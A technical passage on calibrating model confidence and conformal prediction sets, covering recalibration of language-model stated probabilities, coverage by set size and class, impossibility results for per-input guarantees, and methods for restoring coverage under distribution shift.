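The results for Qwen3-8B fit this. After ordinary reinforcement learning for a single correct answer, the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.34 on medical diagnosis, 0.48 on HotPotQA and 0.56 on programming. With the probability penalty, the ECE was 0.02, 0.13 and 0.53. The choice of reward therefore affects calibration, but the comparison has no calibration figures for the model before this training, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning worsened calibration.

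Reinforcement learning can also make sampled sets less varied. Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per patient from a model trained to give one answer, and 30 from a model trained to give three at a time. The first model produced about four different diagnoses on average, and the second produced about eight. When a model repeats one answer, that answer's frequency approaches 1 and the alternatives drop out of the sample, whether or not the repeated answer is correct. However, the first diagnosis from the model trained to give three was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained to give one.

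Direct evidence on instruction tuning and candidate sets is older and weaker. In the kitchen task, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L gave conformal sets that averaged 1.86 options instead of 2.22, with almost the same success rate and the same amount of help. Smaller sets at equal coverage suggest that its scores separated good options from bad ones more clearly, but they don't show whether the scores were better calibrated.

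Wang and colleagues found that in commercial models of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common answer's frequency was often far higher than its accuracy. This gap is consistent with post-training harming calibration, but hard questions could also produce it.

### Corrections without token probabilities

Stated probabilities can be recalibrated the same way as softmax scores. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, examined 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Its stated confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of its answers were correct. The researchers fitted isotonic regression on half the problems and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. This cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, or to between 0.028 and 0.047 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Temperature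 scaling with T = 4.35 lowered average confidence to 58%, still about 6 points too high.

The correction depends on the mix of problems. Before correction, the ECE was 0.10 on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five hardest. A single curve fitted to all levels would probably still overstate confidence on hard problems and understate it on easy ones.

For candidate sets, the analyst should fit the curve to the claimed probability of the whole set, as with softmax sums. If the model always gave sums near 1 on HotPotQA, the curve would replace them with about 0.27, the hit rate for K = 3.

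None of these corrections adds a missing answer to the set. In the olympiad study, three copies of gpt-oss-120b answered in each round, and in 13.2% of rounds none gave a usable answer. In the remaining rounds, the copies' answers included the correct one 54.9% of the time, while the most confident answer alone was correct 49.7% of the time. The gain was only about five percentage points because the copies usually agreed, even when they were wrong.

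## What a corrected set still does not promise

Suppose a classifier's candidate sets contain the true answer for 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones, and 80% of inputs are easy. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the sets meet a 90% target. But the 20% of inputs that are hard account for 60% of the misses. Conformal prediction allows this because it guarantees only marginal coverage, which is the rate over all inputs. Recalibrated sums have a similar weakness, since within-top-K calibration holds only on average over inputs with the same sum, easy or hard.

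*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. A 95% guarantee allows this if at most 5% of patients are that young. In general, a group that makes up a share δ of all inputs can have a miss rate as high as α/δ. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), the sets could miss the answer for half of a group that makes up a fifth of the inputs, if they contained it for all other inputs.

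### Coverage by set size

Users usually can't tell whether an input is hard, but they can see how many labels its set contains. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore grouped 20,000 ImageNet photographs by set size and measured coverage within each group. They used ResNet-152 with a 90% target, and RAPS penalised labels beyond the fifth rank:

| Labels in the set | APS (λ = 0) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
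|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| 2 or 3 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 91% | 71% | none |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 86% | 59% | none |
| More than 100 | 97% | 90% | none | none | none |

In the APS column, the smallest sets missed the answer 12% of the time, while sets of more than 100 labels missed it only 3% of the time. Most users would expect the opposite, because a single label looks like the network's surest answer. A single label also leaves the user no alternatives to check. An overconfident top score can reach the APS threshold alone, which ends the set too early. On hard photographs, the same threshold lets in many unlikely labels.

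The 88% also includes empty sets, which the random factor in APS sometimes produces and which never contain the true answer. If 2% of the sets in that row were empty, the single labels would be right about 90% of the time, so a user still could not treat a lone label as nearly certain.

A light penalty (λ = 0.001) removes the excess coverage in the longer sets, and coverage is between 88% and 93% in every row. With a heavy penalty (λ = 1), no set has more than five labels, so a set misses the true label whenever it ranks sixth or lower. This reverses the pattern, since the longer sets now contain the true label only 83% of the time and single-label sets contain it more often than promised.

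If coverage were 90% for every input, it would also be 90% for every set size, so a deviation in any row proves that coverage is uneven. Equal coverage in every row wouldn't prove that it is even across inputs, because two kinds of input can get sets of the same size. Angelopoulos and colleagues also chose λ automatically, on separate data, to minimize the largest deviation in any row. Across nine networks, the largest deviation ranged from 4.7 to 8.8 points for APS and from 2.4 to 5.9 points for the tuned RAPS.

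### Coverage by class

Coverage can also differ between true labels. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, ran ordinary conformal prediction on ImageNet with a 90% target. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. In a hospital, the candidate sets might similarly often leave out a rare brain haemorrhage when it is the true diagnosis.

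The direct remedy is class-conditional conformal prediction, which gives each label its own threshold, computed only from calibration examples with that label. The usual proof then applies to each class separately. This takes a lot of data, because a 90% target requires at least nine calibration examples for every class, and any label with fewer goes into every set. With ten examples, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and there is still an 11% chance that it covers less than 80% of new cases in that class.

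Clustered conformal prediction pools classes that behave alike:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, summarise each class by a few quantiles of its nonconformity scores, such as the median and the 90% point.
3. Group classes with similar summaries.
4. On the second part, compute one threshold per group. Classes with too few examples to be grouped use a threshold computed from all classes.

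The guarantee now covers each group of classes instead of each class. If the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a group differ by at most ε at every score, coverage for each class in the group is at most ε below the target.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet, using one minus the softmax score as the nonconformity score. Each entry gives the average distance of a class's coverage from 90%, in percentage points, and the average set size:

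| Calibration examples per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 7.7 points, 354 labels | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.4 points, 23 labels | 3.9 points, 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 labels | 3.4 points, 5.1 labels | 3.1 points, 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |

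The first row has 354 labels because, when classes average ten examples, about a third of them will have fewer than nine by chance, and all of those labels enter every set. Clustering avoids this and adds less than one extra label. At 75 examples per class, separate thresholds match its class coverage but still produce larger sets.

The nonconformity score matters as much as the thresholds. With a single threshold for all classes, APS had a class gap of 2.6 points, but its sets held about 26 labels. RAPS had a gap of 3.0 points with 5.1 labels per set.

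Many real collections have a long tail of rare classes, and candidate sets can reach the overall coverage target while missing the true class more often when it is rare. In PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs, 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested three networks with three nonconformity scores each. Overall coverage was within 0.2 points of 90% in all nine cases, but average coverage with each species counted equally was between 46% and 74%.

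They also report that 43% to 74% of species fell below the target, but these figures probably exaggerate the problem. A species with five test images falls below 90% after a single miss, and that would happen 41% of the time even if its true coverage were exactly 90%. The average over species doesn't have this bias, so it is the better evidence.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon propose two compromises for such data. The first divides each label's softmax score by the label's share of the training data, then applies one common threshold. A common species with a score of 0.30 and 3% of the images gets a ratio of 10, while a rare one with a score of 0.02 and 0.01% of the images gets 200 and enters the set first. If the probabilities were exact, this rule would give the highest possible average coverage over species for a given average set size. The second compromise uses a weighted average of the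 common threshold and the label's own threshold. For a 90% target it guarantees only 80% coverage, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

Neither method guarantees coverage averaged over classes. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) provides that guarantee by reweighting the calibration examples. Each of the m classes gets a total weight of 1/m, split equally among its examples, and the threshold is the score below which about 90% of the weight lies. A small correction, equal to the largest weight of any single example, makes the guarantee exact. If more than 10% of classes have no examples, the threshold is infinite. The analyst can lower the weight of those classes, but then their coverage counts for less in the guarantee. An average over classes can also still hide low coverage for a single class, such as water jug.

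### No guarantee for every input

Ideally, the set for each individual photograph or patient would have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. No method can guarantee this for all possible data without making its sets useless. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof for the case where the chance of any exact input recurring is zero, as with photographs.

Pick any photograph x and any label y, however absurd. Suppose that the true source of data is P, and imagine a second source that is almost identical, except that a tiny share ε of its examples are exact copies of x with the label y. On this second source, y is the right answer whenever x comes up. A method that promises coverage of 1 − α for every input must therefore include y in the set for x with probability at least 1 − α. But n calibration examples contain one of the copies with probability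 at most nε, so the method can hardly tell the two sources apart. On the original source,

$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha - n\varepsilon$$

Since ε can be as small as we like, the last term disappears. Every label must then be in the set for every photograph at least 90% of the time, so the sets are no more useful than sets chosen at random. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives a result of this kind from the limits of statistical tests, which can't distinguish two sources that are too similar.

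Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee: coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. Setting the overall miss rate to αδ achieves this. For example, 99% coverage overall ensures 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. They prove, for numerical predictions, that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated inputs.

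The result rules out a guarantee of even coverage across all possible sources of data. A particular network may still have nearly even coverage on a particular source, though nobody could certify this for every input. Guarantees are also possible for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, such as hospitals or age bands, if each group has its own threshold and enough calibration data. Barber and colleagues show that guarantees are feasible for some restricted families of overlapping groups too, such as patients similar to a given patient.

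Extra assumptions can also make it possible to guarantee coverage for every input. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) assume that a model gives a range for each label's probability and that the true probability lies within it. If A has a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, B of 0.3 to 0.4 and C of at most 0.1, the set {A, B} has at least a 90% chance of containing the answer for that input. The guarantee depends on the ranges being correct, which the researchers consider unrealistic to take for granted. They check the ranges using data with known label probabilities, which in practice might come from asking many people to label the same image.

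Exact coverage for every input is also a debatable goal for photographs. If a picture leaves no doubt about its label, a fixed set either contains that label or doesn't. A perfect classifier could reach exactly 90% coverage for each picture only by returning the right label nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prefer to check coverage by set size, while Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider coverage by class more natural here.

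### When the new inputs are different

All the guarantees so far assume that calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, and a change in the data breaks that assumption. If new photographs are blurrier than the calibration photographs, their true labels more often have high nonconformity scores and fall outside the set. A fitted temperature has the same problem, because nothing makes the model's confidence fall as much as the hit rate does.

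Coverage can fall when the mix of inputs changes, even if each kind of input looks the same as before. In the opening example, if the share of hard inputs rises from 20% to 50%, overall coverage drops from 90% to 82.5%. So uneven coverage is a risk even for someone who cares only about the average. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found both kinds of failure on images of tissue samples. The sets met their coverage target on familiar data, but missed it on images from a different domain and on familiar images resampled to a different mix of labels.

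A temperature fitted on clean data may not correct confidence on corrupted data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted T on clean satellite images and tested the result on images with added cloud. At cloud severity 3, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that temperature scaling still helped in many cases on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, but performed much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. Calibration error rose with severity for every method it tested, including its own.

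Conformal thresholds also miss their coverage target when the images change only mildly. Kasa and Taylor set thresholds on ImageNet photographs and applied them unchanged to ImageNet-V2, which its makers collected to resemble the original as closely as possible. With a 99% target, a ResNet-50 covered 97%, so the miss rate roughly tripled even though the average set grew from 32 labels to 51. Coverage also fell below a 90% target for every network they tried, both on ImageNet-V2 and on collections of corrupted photographs, drawings and deliberately difficult images. Larger and more accurate networks generally lost less coverage.

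### Restoring coverage

Fresh calibration data is the most reliable remedy. When Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2, RAPS sets contained the true label between 89.8% and 90.1% of the time for all nine networks. This required larger sets, with 5.7 labels instead of 2.1 for ResNet-152.

Recalibrating on fresh data restores coverage only on average. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital and tested it on a mixture with 10% from another. After calibration on the mixture, ordinary conformal sets contained the true label 90% of the time overall, but far less often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The researchers used part of the new data to train a second, simpler model that predicts whether the classifier's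 answer is right. If the classifier says "tumour" and the second model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the two labels get scores of 0.7 and 0.3. A conformal threshold set on the rest of the new data then guarantees average coverage. This method improved coverage on the unreliable images with sets of about the same size, while retraining the classifier gave needlessly large sets. But the second model may be poor if there are very few new labels.

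Reweighting doesn't require new labelled examples if the analyst knows how the mix of conditions has changed. Suppose a disease makes up 5% of the calibration data but 20% of the cases at a new clinic. Each calibration example with the disease gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, every other example gets a weight of 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84, and the analyst sets the threshold from the weighted scores. This works if each condition still looks the same in the images. Reweighting can also be used when the inputs change, but the weights are harder to estimate, and it can't make up for kinds of input that are missing from the calibration data.

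If none of the new inputs are labelled, the network's own predictions can serve as provisional labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta randomise these labels where the classifier is unsure (*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, 2026). On three small image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger.

A developer may also have no data from the new source. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared corrections on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten real examples, improved calibration on changed data but often worsened it on unchanged data. Ordinary temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as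 a method designed for changed data. For averages of several networks, the added pictures often made calibration worse. Correcting each network before averaging worked better on changed data, while correcting after averaging, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend, worked better on unchanged data.

When true answers arrive soon after each prediction, the threshold can follow the data. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed such an online method in 2021. It adjusts the permitted miss rate α_t after every input:

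$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the answer and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance at one miss for every nine hits. Because the set holds every label once α_t reaches 0 and none once it reaches 1, α_t can never drift far outside that range. After 10,000 inputs, the overall miss rate is therefore within about 0.9 points of 10%, however the data change. This is again only an average, now over time, and the misses can still cluster in the weeks after a sudden change or in one group of patients throughout.
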